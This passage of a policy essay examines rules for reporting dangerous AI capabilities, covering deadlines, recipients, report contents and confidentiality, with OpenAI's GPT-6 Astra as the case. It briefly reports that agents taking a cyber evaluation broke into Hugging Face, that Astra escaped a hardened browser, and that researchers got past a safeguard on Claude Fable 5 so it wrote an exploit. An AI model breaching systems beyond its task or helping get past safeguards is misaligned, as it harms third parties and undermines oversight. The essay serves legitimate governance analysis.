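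But they adopted different parts, so nobody can compare their results directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital and whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. Epoch AI's scheme also covers ordinary research work, but it does not rank the tasks by how close they are to a red line. To turn it into a zoning taxonomy, somebody would still have to decide which of the sixty-odd tasks people must keep doing themselves.

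## When should a capability be reported?

A taxonomy can settle which results a developer must report, but a rule also needs to specify which event starts the deadline. The choice of event can matter more than the length of the deadline. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it announced that it believed Astra met the threshold, and on 3 September it began releasing the model. A seven-day deadline would have fallen three weeks before release if it had started on 6 August, but five days after release began if it had started on 1 September.

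### Possible starting points

| Starting point | What is known | What a recipient can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training run | Compute, data and perhaps a forecast | Reserve testers; ask how the developer will protect the model |
| Checkpoint result | What an unfinished version did in a test | Ask for more tests while the developer can still change the training |
| Confirmed finding | That the capability is real, and roughly how reliable it is | Run its own tests; warn the people who would have to defend against it |
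| First internal deployment | How the model behaves with real tools and data | Check the company's internal controls and its protection against theft |
| Partner access | How the nearly finished model and its safeguards perform | Help defenders prepare; ask for a smaller or later release |
| Public release | What the developer found, but not what users will find | Respond to misuse; ask the developer to restrict access |
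| Material change after release | What new training, tools or users have added | Ask for new tests or restrictions, although attackers may already have the model |

The recipient of a report has the most influence before outsiders have the model. In June 2026, before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its rollout, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman told his staff that the rollout would be limited. After a full launch, the same request would have required OpenAI to take the model away from paying customers. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them.

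These events do not always happen in the order the table lists them. Staff may use a model as a coding agent for weeks before testers confirm a dangerous capability, and a partner may get access while tests continue. A rule can allow for this by naming several starting points and counting the deadline from whichever comes first.

Of the possible starting points for reporting, a material change is the hardest to assign a date. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and then used it to power always-on agents called "dots", which it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 29 September. According to the text archived by AGORA, California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. A model that runs all day with new tools may be able to do things it could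 not do in the original tests, yet a developer could argue that agents built on an unchanged model modify nothing. A better definition would cover any change to the training, tools or computing budget that makes the earlier test results a poor guide to what the system can now do.

### What do "known" and "discovered" mean?

SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, but the law does not define the word. A compliance guide on Mondaq advises companies to define it themselves, which would let them decide when their own deadline starts.

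A developer learns about a capability in steps, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company ran the decisive tests "over the past few days" and reached its conclusion "last night", which was 6 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, dates the same conclusion to 7 August. A one-day difference hardly matters under a 15-day reporting deadline, but it is a third of a 72-hour one.

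The gap between suspicion and belief is much larger. A company that "cannot rule out" a capability may still think the model probably lacks it. A reporting rule that applies when a developer "knows or reasonably believes" that a model has a capability, like the one proposed in the AI Incident Reporting Act, might therefore not have covered Astra in early August. But OpenAI described the model's performance as strong, so a regulator could have argued that the rule did cover it. A drafter who wants reports at the stage of suspicion should write that into the rule, for example by requiring a report when a developer has credible evidence of a capability and has not ruled it out.

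It also matters whose knowledge starts the deadline. If it started only once leadership had made a decision, a company could delay it by postponing a meeting. But if any employee's observation were enough, it might start when a contractor saw a log file without understanding it. In its guidance on chemical risks, the US Environmental Protection Agency treats a company as having information once an officer or employee capable of appreciating its significance obtains it. Under this test, the deadline would start when an engineer on a cyber evaluation team saw a model break out of a browser, even if no manager had heard about it. The deadline can allow the company a little time to check the result.

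Reporting rules need a default for ambiguous test results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did well on that test too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. If a rule had counted only results with no suspected contamination, OpenAI could have ignored the perfect score until the new test was ready, while a rule that counted every high score would have required a report even if Astra had memorised the answers.

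A worrying result could become reportable unless the developer shows within a set number of days that it is a false alarm. OpenAI already uses a sensible default of this kind for security alerts. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

Any rule based on discovery also rewards a company for not looking. A developer that postpones its cyber tests until the week before release will discover nothing until then. The rule should therefore require tests at certain points, such as before staff start using the model widely. New York's "reasonable belief" wording does not solve this, because it does not cover a developer that has avoided learning the facts.

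### Does internal use count?

Under SB 53, use by a developer's own staff is not deployment. Besides periodic risk summaries, the law requires a large developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but it does not define how much use is extensive.

Internal use should have its own starting point for reporting because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that companies use their most capable systems internally first, including for AI research, with little outside oversight. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that tests just before release come too late for some dangers, such as model theft, misuse by insiders and harmful actions by the model itself.

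OpenAI's rules reflect some of this, since they require safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Before most staff could use Astra as a coding agent, it had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended, and go through a period of restricted use. A company that works this way can identify the date when wider internal use begins, and a reporting rule could use that date.

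Even so, such a rule would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents responsible were taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym rather than doing ordinary work. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and large training runs. After the break-in, it extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. From 7 August, it monitored all use of Astra with tools.

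A reporting rule could define internal use just as broadly, but then developers would have to report almost every frontier model as soon as testers gave it access to a command line. A definition that broad makes more sense for monitoring. For reporting, internal deployment could begin when people outside the teams that build and test the model first use it for their work. Before then, credible test results would be a separate trigger for reporting.

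The line between testing and use is also unclear outside the company. SB 53 doesn't count outside access as deployment if it is mainly for development or evaluation. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions first to a small group of "alpha testers". If one of these testers were a bank that used the model to look for flaws in its own software, it would be both evaluating the model and benefiting from it. A developer could let such testers use a powerful model for months and argue that it had not deployed it. A time limit would help, such as counting any outside access as deployment after 30 days.

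### The Astra dates under different rules

Suppose that each type of rule in the table had been in force and had covered Astra, and that OpenAI reached its conclusions on the dates it gave publicly. The resulting dates are hypothetical and do not show whether OpenAI complied with any law.

| Type of rule | Starting point | Report due | Compared with release on 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute notice within two weeks, as in the EU | OpenAI learns that training will pass the threshold | Date unpublished, probably well before August | Before |
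| Suspicion, 72 hours | "Cannot rule out", 6 August | 9 August | 25 days before |
| Knowledge or reasonable belief, seven days, as in H.R. 9477, if suspicion is enough | 6 August | 13 August | 21 days before |
| The same rule, if suspicion is not enough | "We now believe", 1 September | 8 September | 5 days after |
| Confirmed finding, 15 days (the length of SB 53's incident deadline) | 1 September | 16 September | 13 days after |
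| Summary of risk from internal use every three months, as in SB 53 | Assessment on 6 August | Next summary, by early November at the latest | Up to two months after |
| Public report at deployment, as in SB 53 | First outside access for use | 3 September | Same day |
| Incidents only | A qualifying incident | Nothing due for test results | – |
| Voluntary government access, as in Executive Order 14409 | Counted back from partner access | Nothing due; access could start on 4 August | Up to 30 days before |

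Even a 72-hour deadline starting with OpenAI's announcement that Astra was Critical would have expired on 4 September, a day after release began. Shortening a deadline that starts at confirmation doesn't reliably provide warning before release, because a company may confirm a finding and release the model in the same week.

OpenAI went public sooner than any of the capability rules in the table would have required. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company also voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. The August announcement contained no test scores. OpenAI published some on 1 September, along with descriptions of how Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Anyone relying only on the September announcement would have had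 two days to prepare.

The first release went to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A rule that applied only from general public release would have delayed the report by a few more days.

Little is known about the government's review of Astra except that it took place, and the White House does not plan to publish the framework behind it, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). In the week of OpenAI's first announcement, companies briefed on the framework still did not know how long a review would take or who would see the models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the executive order sets no deadlines for the government's response. Outsiders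 therefore cannot tell whether early notice of Astra's abilities changed what the government did.

### Early reports or better ones?

Waiting has advantages. OpenAI took almost four weeks to go from suspicion to belief, and its evidence was much better by the end. In an analysis for state legislators, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting could leave society unprepared.

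That dilemma is less serious for reports than for costly measures. Delaying a model can cost its developer a great deal, whereas a notice does not oblige anyone to act. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. A one-page notice would have added almost no work. Notices can also be a small burden on the recipient. Suppose five developers each sent four early notices a year and three-quarters of the suspicions proved wrong. A government institute would read 15 unnecessary pages a year. Fifteen unnecessary full reports, each with test logs and methods, would waste much more effort.

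A more serious objection is that a report may spur rivals to hurry. Pistillo and Stix discuss Shevlane and colleagues' (2023) suggestion that developers wait until deployment to share detailed results, because earlier sharing might encourage a race. They reply that a neutral institute that keeps the information confidential would largely remove this danger. This answers the objection for reports to a government, provided the institute does keep them confidential, but not for public announcements.

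A developer that fears a suspension like Anthropic's in June will also interpret "credible evidence" as narrowly as it can. A rule could reduce that temptation by stating, as H.R. 9477 does, that an early notice alone is not grounds for restricting a model. Officials could still restrict the model if their own tests or the full report gave them a reason.

### A short notice, then a full report

A rule can provide both early and complete information by requiring a short notice when a capability is first suspected and a full report later. The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, takes this staged approach to significant incidents in critical sectors. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month of that notification.

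American AI laws contain only part of such a system. California and New York let developers amend an incident report when they learn more, but do not require them to. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, including for information that emerges after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It could therefore require a second report on an incident without a new law.

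For capabilities, a staged rule might set these deadlines:

- **First notice:** within 72 hours after a qualified employee sees credible evidence of a listed capability, unless the developer rules it out in that time. The notice names the model, the suspected capability and the test, and states whether anyone is already using the model.
- **Full report:** within 30 days of the notice, or 14 days before anyone outside the company gets the model for use, whichever is earlier. It includes unfinished tests and says what remains to be done.
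- **Update:** within 72 hours after the developer's conclusion changes, and always before release. If the suspicion proves wrong, the update withdraws the notice.

For Astra, the first notice would have been due by 9 August. The full report would have been due on 20 August, the earlier of its two deadlines, because 30 days after the notice would have been 8 September, after the release. OpenAI had not finished its assessment by 20 August and would have said so in the report. The conclusion it announced on 1 September would have required an update before the release on 3 September, a day sooner than the 72-hour limit alone would have required.

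The drafter must also decide what happens when a developer discovers a capability less than 14 days before a planned release. The rule could make the developer wait until 14 days after the full report, which would protect the recipient's time to respond but bring the rule closer to a licence. Or it could let the developer go ahead once it has sent the notice and whatever evidence it has. The second option is easier to reconcile with a voluntary system such as the American one, but it gives developers a reason to test late, so it would need firm dates for the tests.

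The recipient needs deadlines too. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious threats, according to PYMNTS. A reporting rule could give an institute two working days to acknowledge a first notice and a week to say whether it wants to test the model. If the institute missed those deadlines, the developer could proceed, and there would be a record that the government had received a warning in time.

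## Who should receive the report, and what should it contain?

A report on a dangerous capability should go to someone who can understand it, act on it and keep it secret. No existing body does all three well, so under the more detailed proposals the report goes first to one recipient, who can then pass on parts of it.

### Comparing the recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says a government recipient should have information security, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. The table applies roughly the same tests to every likely recipient.

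| Recipient | Expertise | Power to act | Independence | Ability to keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Strong on testing models | Weak; most cannot give orders | Independent of developers, less so of its own government | Good if it has secure systems and cleared staff |
| Regulator, such as the EU AI Office | Mixed | Strong; can demand information and support fines or restrictions | Independent of developers, who may fear it | Good, but a report may become evidence in a case |
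| Security agency | Strong on cyberattacks and weapons | Strong within its remit | May want the capability for its own operations | Very strong |
| Other developers | Strong | Can test and protect their own models | Weak; they compete with the company that reports | Weak where the information is commercially valuable |
| Defenders of critical systems | Strong on their own systems | Can patch and monitor those systems | Mostly good | Varies widely; there are thousands of them |
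| Foreign institute | Strong in a few countries | Can warn its own government | Independent of the developer's home government | Depends on agreements between the two states |
| The public | Includes many outside experts | Can put pressure on companies and governments | High | None |

Pistillo and Stix choose the institutes as recipients. Their staff know how to test models, they do not compete with the companies, and in most countries they cannot punish anyone, so a company has less reason to hold back information. But an institute without powers cannot postpone the release of the exploit writer or patch servers itself, so it has to persuade somebody who can. An institute may also depend heavily on its own government, as the American one does.

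Security agencies can keep secrets and know how to handle an exploit, but they may prefer to use it than have the flaw fixed. A columnist for Semafor argues that the real use of the US framework is to give the government a head start, which could be valuable for offensive cyber operations as well as defence. An agency that wants to exploit a flaw has a reason not to tell the people who run the vulnerable servers, who most need to know.

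### The clearinghouse proposal

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a clearinghouse, an office that collects reports and forwards them. The idea is adapted from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw often tells a coordinator, who alerts the people able to fix it before the flaw becomes public.

The proposed system has three roles. Finders discover the capability, and may be developers, hired evaluators, independent researchers or government testers. The coordinator, preferably a US government office, receives the reports and sorts them. Defenders act on the reports, and include government agencies, AI companies and private firms in the threatened field, such as companies that make DNA to order.

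In their cyber scenario, a developer discovers partway through a training run that its model can attack critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which informs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find and patch flaws. A year later an adversary builds a similar model, and its attacks achieve almost nothing. The scenario is invented, and it assumes that the agencies can patch the systems before the adversary catches up, which could be the hardest part at many hospitals and water companies.

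O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is cheap for a national warning system, but most of the American institute's entire 2026 budget. They considered several hosts for the coordinator, including the institute, which is not a regulator, and CISA, which already shares warnings with private companies.

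A central office gives finders an obvious place to report, but it is also a target for thieves. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want the coordinator to collect only the information it needs to sort the reports.

### What should other developers receive?

If one company's model can write exploits, a rival's model may soon be able to as well, and the rival may not have run a test that would reveal this. Kolt and colleagues propose letting developers receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards if they contribute their own. Only governments would receive details of how a company built its model.

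This reciprocity gives companies a reason to join. But a company that refuses to join may still have a dangerous model, and withholding a warning from it could hurt everyone else. An exception for urgent warnings would reduce that risk without giving non-members the other benefits.

The Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement in March 2025 under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This was progress, because a year earlier O'Brien and colleagues had found that companies avoided sharing test results: they feared losing intellectual property and did not know whether antitrust law allowed it. The agreement still covers only the forum's members, and TechCentral describes xAI as the only major frontier developer outside it. Members can also share information with each other without warning governments or hospitals.

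### The contents of a usable report

Suppose the developer of the exploit writer tests an unreleased version on 20 widely used, fully patched server programs. The model takes control of seven without human help. The table shows what a report on this finding might contain.

| Item | What the report should state | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat | What the model can do, and who could use it to cause harm | Finds and exploits unknown server flaws; a user with no hacking skills could direct it |
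| Test | Model version, tasks, scoring and a sample task | Checkpoint of 3 March; 20 programs; success means full control; one transcript attached |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget | The developer's best agent software; no extra training; 50 million tokens per program |
| Result and uncertainty | Score, number of attempts, margin of error and a comparison | 7 of 20, or 35% (95% interval: 15% to 59%); the previous model managed one |
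| Safeguards | Which were on during the test, and which the developer plans | All off; filters planned but untested |
| Access and release | Who can use the model now, and who will be able to later | 300 employees now; two partners from 1 May; the public from 1 June |
| Conclusion | What the developer infers, and what would change its mind | Above its own threshold; would reconsider if the test programs were misconfigured |

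The interval is valid only if the 20 programs are a fair sample of server software. A recipient would need to know how the developer chose them, because seven successes on the 20 easiest programs would be much weaker evidence of capability.

The exploits should be sent separately from the report, because the makers of the seven programs need the technical details to write patches, but most readers do not. If the institute doubts the result, it can watch the exploits run on an isolated machine.

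*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already provides a detailed template for reporting chemical and biological tests. It sets out 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how testers built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point for each it partially satisfies, and nothing otherwise. For example, to get full credit for explaining what a score means, a report must give the range of scores that would indicate a dangerous capability or its absence, and state whether the developer chose that range before or after the test.

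STREAM covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming or uplift trials. It grades how well a test is reported rather than how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test perfectly. Grading only the reporting is sensible, because a reader who has the details can see that the test was bad.

### How do published reports score?

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three public reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 23 criteria, it recorded the best performance in any of the reports. Eight criteria were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight were satisfied only in part, and no report met the remaining seven.

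Individual tests did worse than this combined score. The table shows the best-documented test in each report.

| Report | Criteria at least partly satisfied, best test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 that applied |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports included a sample question, full elicitation details, or a concrete account of the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. An official would want all three before deciding how seriously to take a result.

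Some omissions were easy to fix and affected what readers could conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as its older model o1. This version of the test asked for the single correct answer to each question. When the test's makers used their own harder format, in which a model must pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier format may have hidden the improvement.

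Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini beat them on three of six tests and was plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who took the harder version of the test. Still, without any human scores, readers could tell that the model had improved but not whether it performed well.

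The study is small and now old. Its three scorers all helped to write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing them. They chose companies that were already among the most open, so the average report at the time was probably worse. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

A total score can also hide an important gap. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), another scheme for scoring model documentation, assigns 25% of the total to safety evaluations and only 4% to risk mitigations. A developer could therefore document no risk mitigations and still score 96%. A reporting rule would be safer with a short list of compulsory items than with a minimum total score.

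In some respects, the EU's Code of Practice sets stricter requirements for model reports than STREAM does. The provider must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, whereas one example is enough under STREAM. Random sampling makes it harder for the provider to pick flattering examples. However, the AI Office receives the report only around the time of release, so the Code is a better guide to what a capability report should contain than to when it should be submitted.

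### How much should a developer reveal about training?

Kolt and colleagues would give governments information about a model's architecture, data and training techniques. O'Brien and colleagues would leave all of this out of capability reports, because it is commercially sensitive and a thief could use it to build a competing system.

For a report on one capability, O'Brien and colleagues have the better argument, because an official doesn't need to know how to build a model that writes exploits in order to prepare for one. Elicitation is the exception. If the model wrote exploits only after special training, the recipient needs to know, since an attacker without the model's weights might be unable to repeat that training. The report can state that the developer used extra training, and roughly how much, without describing the method.

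Someone should still check the details that a developer leaves out of its public report. STREAM allows a developer to withhold sensitive information if it shows the information to an independent party, such as an AI safety institute, and publishes that party's statement about it. The developer can also black out the dangerous parts of a sample question and leave enough for readers to judge the difficulty.

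### One finding, four versions

Intelligence agencies have long had to warn people who are not allowed to see the evidence. One way they do this is with a tearline, a portion of a secret report that gives the substance without the sources or methods. Originally, an official could tear the page at a line and hand over the part below it. Pistillo and Stix suggest using tearlines for AI capabilities.

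The finding about the exploit writer could produce four documents:

| Version | Readers | What it contains in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | Cleared staff at the institute | Everything in the earlier table, with the transcript and elicitation details |
| Controlled summary | The regulator, CISA and selected security officials | The developer, the result, the margin of error, the safeguards and the release dates, but no transcript or prompts |
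| Tearline | Hospitals, banks, other developers and foreign institutes | "An unreleased AI model can take over some fully patched servers without human help. Similar attacks may become common within months. Prepare to patch faster and isolate important systems." |
| Public notice | Everyone | A developer has reported an advanced cyber capability; an institute is examining it; a fuller account will follow by a stated date |

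A controlled document is unclassified, but officials must still protect it. Normally, only people with a security clearance and a need to know can see a classified document. In the United States, the classification level depends on the damage that disclosure could do to national security: "confidential" for damage, "secret" for serious damage and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage.

Too much secrecy would keep the report's warnings from people who need them. A hospital's network manager, for example, probably has no clearance and so could not receive a warning issued only at the "secret" level. Writing the tearline (the version meant for wider release) at the same time as the full report avoids a later argument over which sentences are safe to release.

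### Can the report itself do harm?

According to Pistillo and Stix, Shevlane and colleagues worried about a race between developers, and also that test results might reveal a new method of attack to a hostile government. Separate versions of the report reduce this second danger because the people most likely to leak or misuse the details never get them.

These measures do less to keep reporting from speeding up the race between developers. Competitors can learn from even a vague public notice that something is possible, which may be enough for them to invest in it. Removing the developer's name is weak protection when only a few companies could have built the model, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers may be able to work out the name from the tests.

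But rivals often learn about a capability anyway, from staff who change jobs or from the developer's own marketing. A report adds competitive pressure only by letting them know sooner, perhaps by two months, and it gives defenders the same extra time. That trade-off looks worthwhile for server flaws, which defenders can patch. It is harder to justify for a biological capability if there is no countermeasure to prepare, and in that case delaying the public notice, or even the tearline, would be reasonable.

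### Firewalls and safe harbours

A company may keep quiet if officials could use its report against it. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave other companies reason to worry about this. According to TechCentral, researchers at Amazon got past a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, and the model identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote an exploit. Anthropic said the researchers had simply asked the model to read some code and fix it. The Commerce Department then placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, although Anthropic argued that less capable models from its rivals could do the same.

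Existing law can also punish testers for the discovery itself. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a tester who asks a model about nuclear weapons and receives classified information in the answer might have broken the Atomic Energy Act by receiving it.

One remedy is a firewall between the staff who receive reports and those who impose penalties. Pistillo and Stix propose this for the EU AI Office, which has both the technical role of an institute and the powers of a regulator. Their precedent is the EU's securities authority, whose staff can disclose confidential information only in a form that does not identify individual firms. But under a complete firewall, technical staff who learned that a dangerous model was about to be released could not tell the enforcement staff. The rule would need an exception for imminent danger, and companies would need to know the terms of that exception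 in advance.

A safe harbour protects a company from legal liability for what it reports in good faith. EU money-laundering law protects companies and their staff in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives part of the penalty for companies that voluntarily disclose their own violations. Pistillo and Stix also mention the EU's treatment of cartels, in which the first company to provide enough evidence escapes all fines. That approach would work badly for AI, because cartel members confess for fear that another member will do so first, whereas a developer may be the only one who knows what its model can do.

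A safe harbour should cover only the report and the testing behind it. If the developer reports the exploit writer and then releases it without safeguards, the report should not protect the developer from the consequences of the release. H.R. 9477 similarly restricts the use of reports against developers while leaving governments free to prevent a risk.

Neither remedy removes every reason not to report, since officials may still ask for a delay and customers may still be scared off. A penalty for failing to report would therefore have to accompany the protections. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results can itself discourage thorough testing, which is another reason to make the tests compulsory.

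### Should the criteria be public?

The US government's capability threshold under Executive Order 14409 is classified, and the government has not published its framework, although the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor.

There are good reasons to keep tests secret, since developers could train on published problems and foreign hackers could learn which attacks the government can detect. The administration has also shown little enthusiasm for formal regulation. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Semafor's columnist is sympathetic to secrecy where it gives the government a strategic advantage, and he thinks critics overestimate what the government is hiding, because nobody yet has a method that can certify a model as safe.

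His own article contains the obvious objection that nobody would trust a secret procedure for approving drugs or testing cars. Developers have a more practical complaint, which is that although the framework is voluntary and they have no formal duty to predict, they still have to plan a release around a review that could take up to 30 days.

De Mooy accepts the security review and the classified tests, but she wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence, and how the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal, and release would be the default if a review ran out of time. For the public, she proposes annual figures on the number, length and outcome of reviews, and prompt notice of any restriction. However, she writes that days after the president signed the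 order, the administration reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing its assessments of models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, focuses on who checks the government. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have access, chosen by unpublished criteria.

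Outside assessors would make errors less likely, and the research centres take no money from the developers whose models they would test. The centres are less independent of the government, because Liu would have the Defense Department appoint them and the NSA is part of that department. Neither of her two remedies would make the capability threshold public, so a developer would be no better able to predict whether its model was covered.

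The argument for secrecy applies much more to the test problems than to the definition. Announcing that a model is covered if it "can take over fully patched servers without human help" would barely help an attacker, and OpenAI already publishes a threshold of this kind. It is less clear whether to publish the exact pass mark, because a developer might aim just below it. The government could keep the pass mark secret, publish the rest of the definition, and offer an early opinion to any developer whose model might be close to the mark.

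### A standards body or a federal agency?

In the summer of 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a recipient outside the government. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and that the industry funds and the government oversees. AI companies would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most seats on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass its assessment to enter the US market.

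TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with its direction but wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models.

An industry-funded body could probably pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for the developers, which a government agency often cannot. It might also earn the developers' trust sooner. But the companies would supply its budget, and having a majority of independent directors would not entirely offset their influence. It would also need cleared staff and secure buildings before it could handle classified reports. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that comparable international bodies worked because members faced real consequences for ignoring them. When compliance is voluntary, he said, the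 outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He also warned that a process limited to the companies would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something".

A federal agency would have that power from the start, so companies might tell it as little as possible. Hassabis's body would face the same problem once its tests became compulsory, since failing them would keep a model off the market. The choice between the two therefore matters more for independence than for candour, because the industry could capture Hassabis's body and the White House could capture the agency.

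Neither design replaces a duty to report. A body that first sees a model 30 days before release cannot give early warning of an ability the developer noticed in training six months earlier. The standards body could receive those early reports and run the tests, while an agency enforced the duty and decided on any restriction. This would also separate the two roles, as a firewall is meant to do inside a single regulator.

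### Exchange between countries

The seven vulnerable programs in the example run on servers worldwide, so a warning that stays in the developer's home country protects only some of the people at risk. Pistillo and Stix want institutes to alert one another when a model reaches a listed precursory capability, if the recipient can protect the information.

Some of the legal agreements needed for this already exist. The EU has agreements with Britain and the United States on exchanging classified information. Under the agreement with Britain, each side must protect what it receives as well as it protects its own secrets, limit access to people with security clearance, and get written approval before passing anything on. American and British nuclear regulators exchange unclassified technical information under a separate arrangement.

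The institutes made a promising start on cooperation. In 2024 the British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding, under which the British institute shared its test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American one. Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and Singapore, and an international network of institutes first met that November.

Such exchange depends on politics. The White House asked to review new models before the British institute tested them. It has reportedly dropped the request, but the request made British access uncertain without any technical change. Institutes can agree on secure channels and common forms, but their governments decide what they can share.

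A tearline is the version most likely to be passed on, because it contains no trade secrets and does not have to name the developer. The approval rules can still delay it. If the British institute learned about the exploit writer from its American counterpart, it might need American consent before warning a hospital in France. The American institute could avoid this delay by marking the tearline as releasable to partner institutes and their defenders when it first sends the report.
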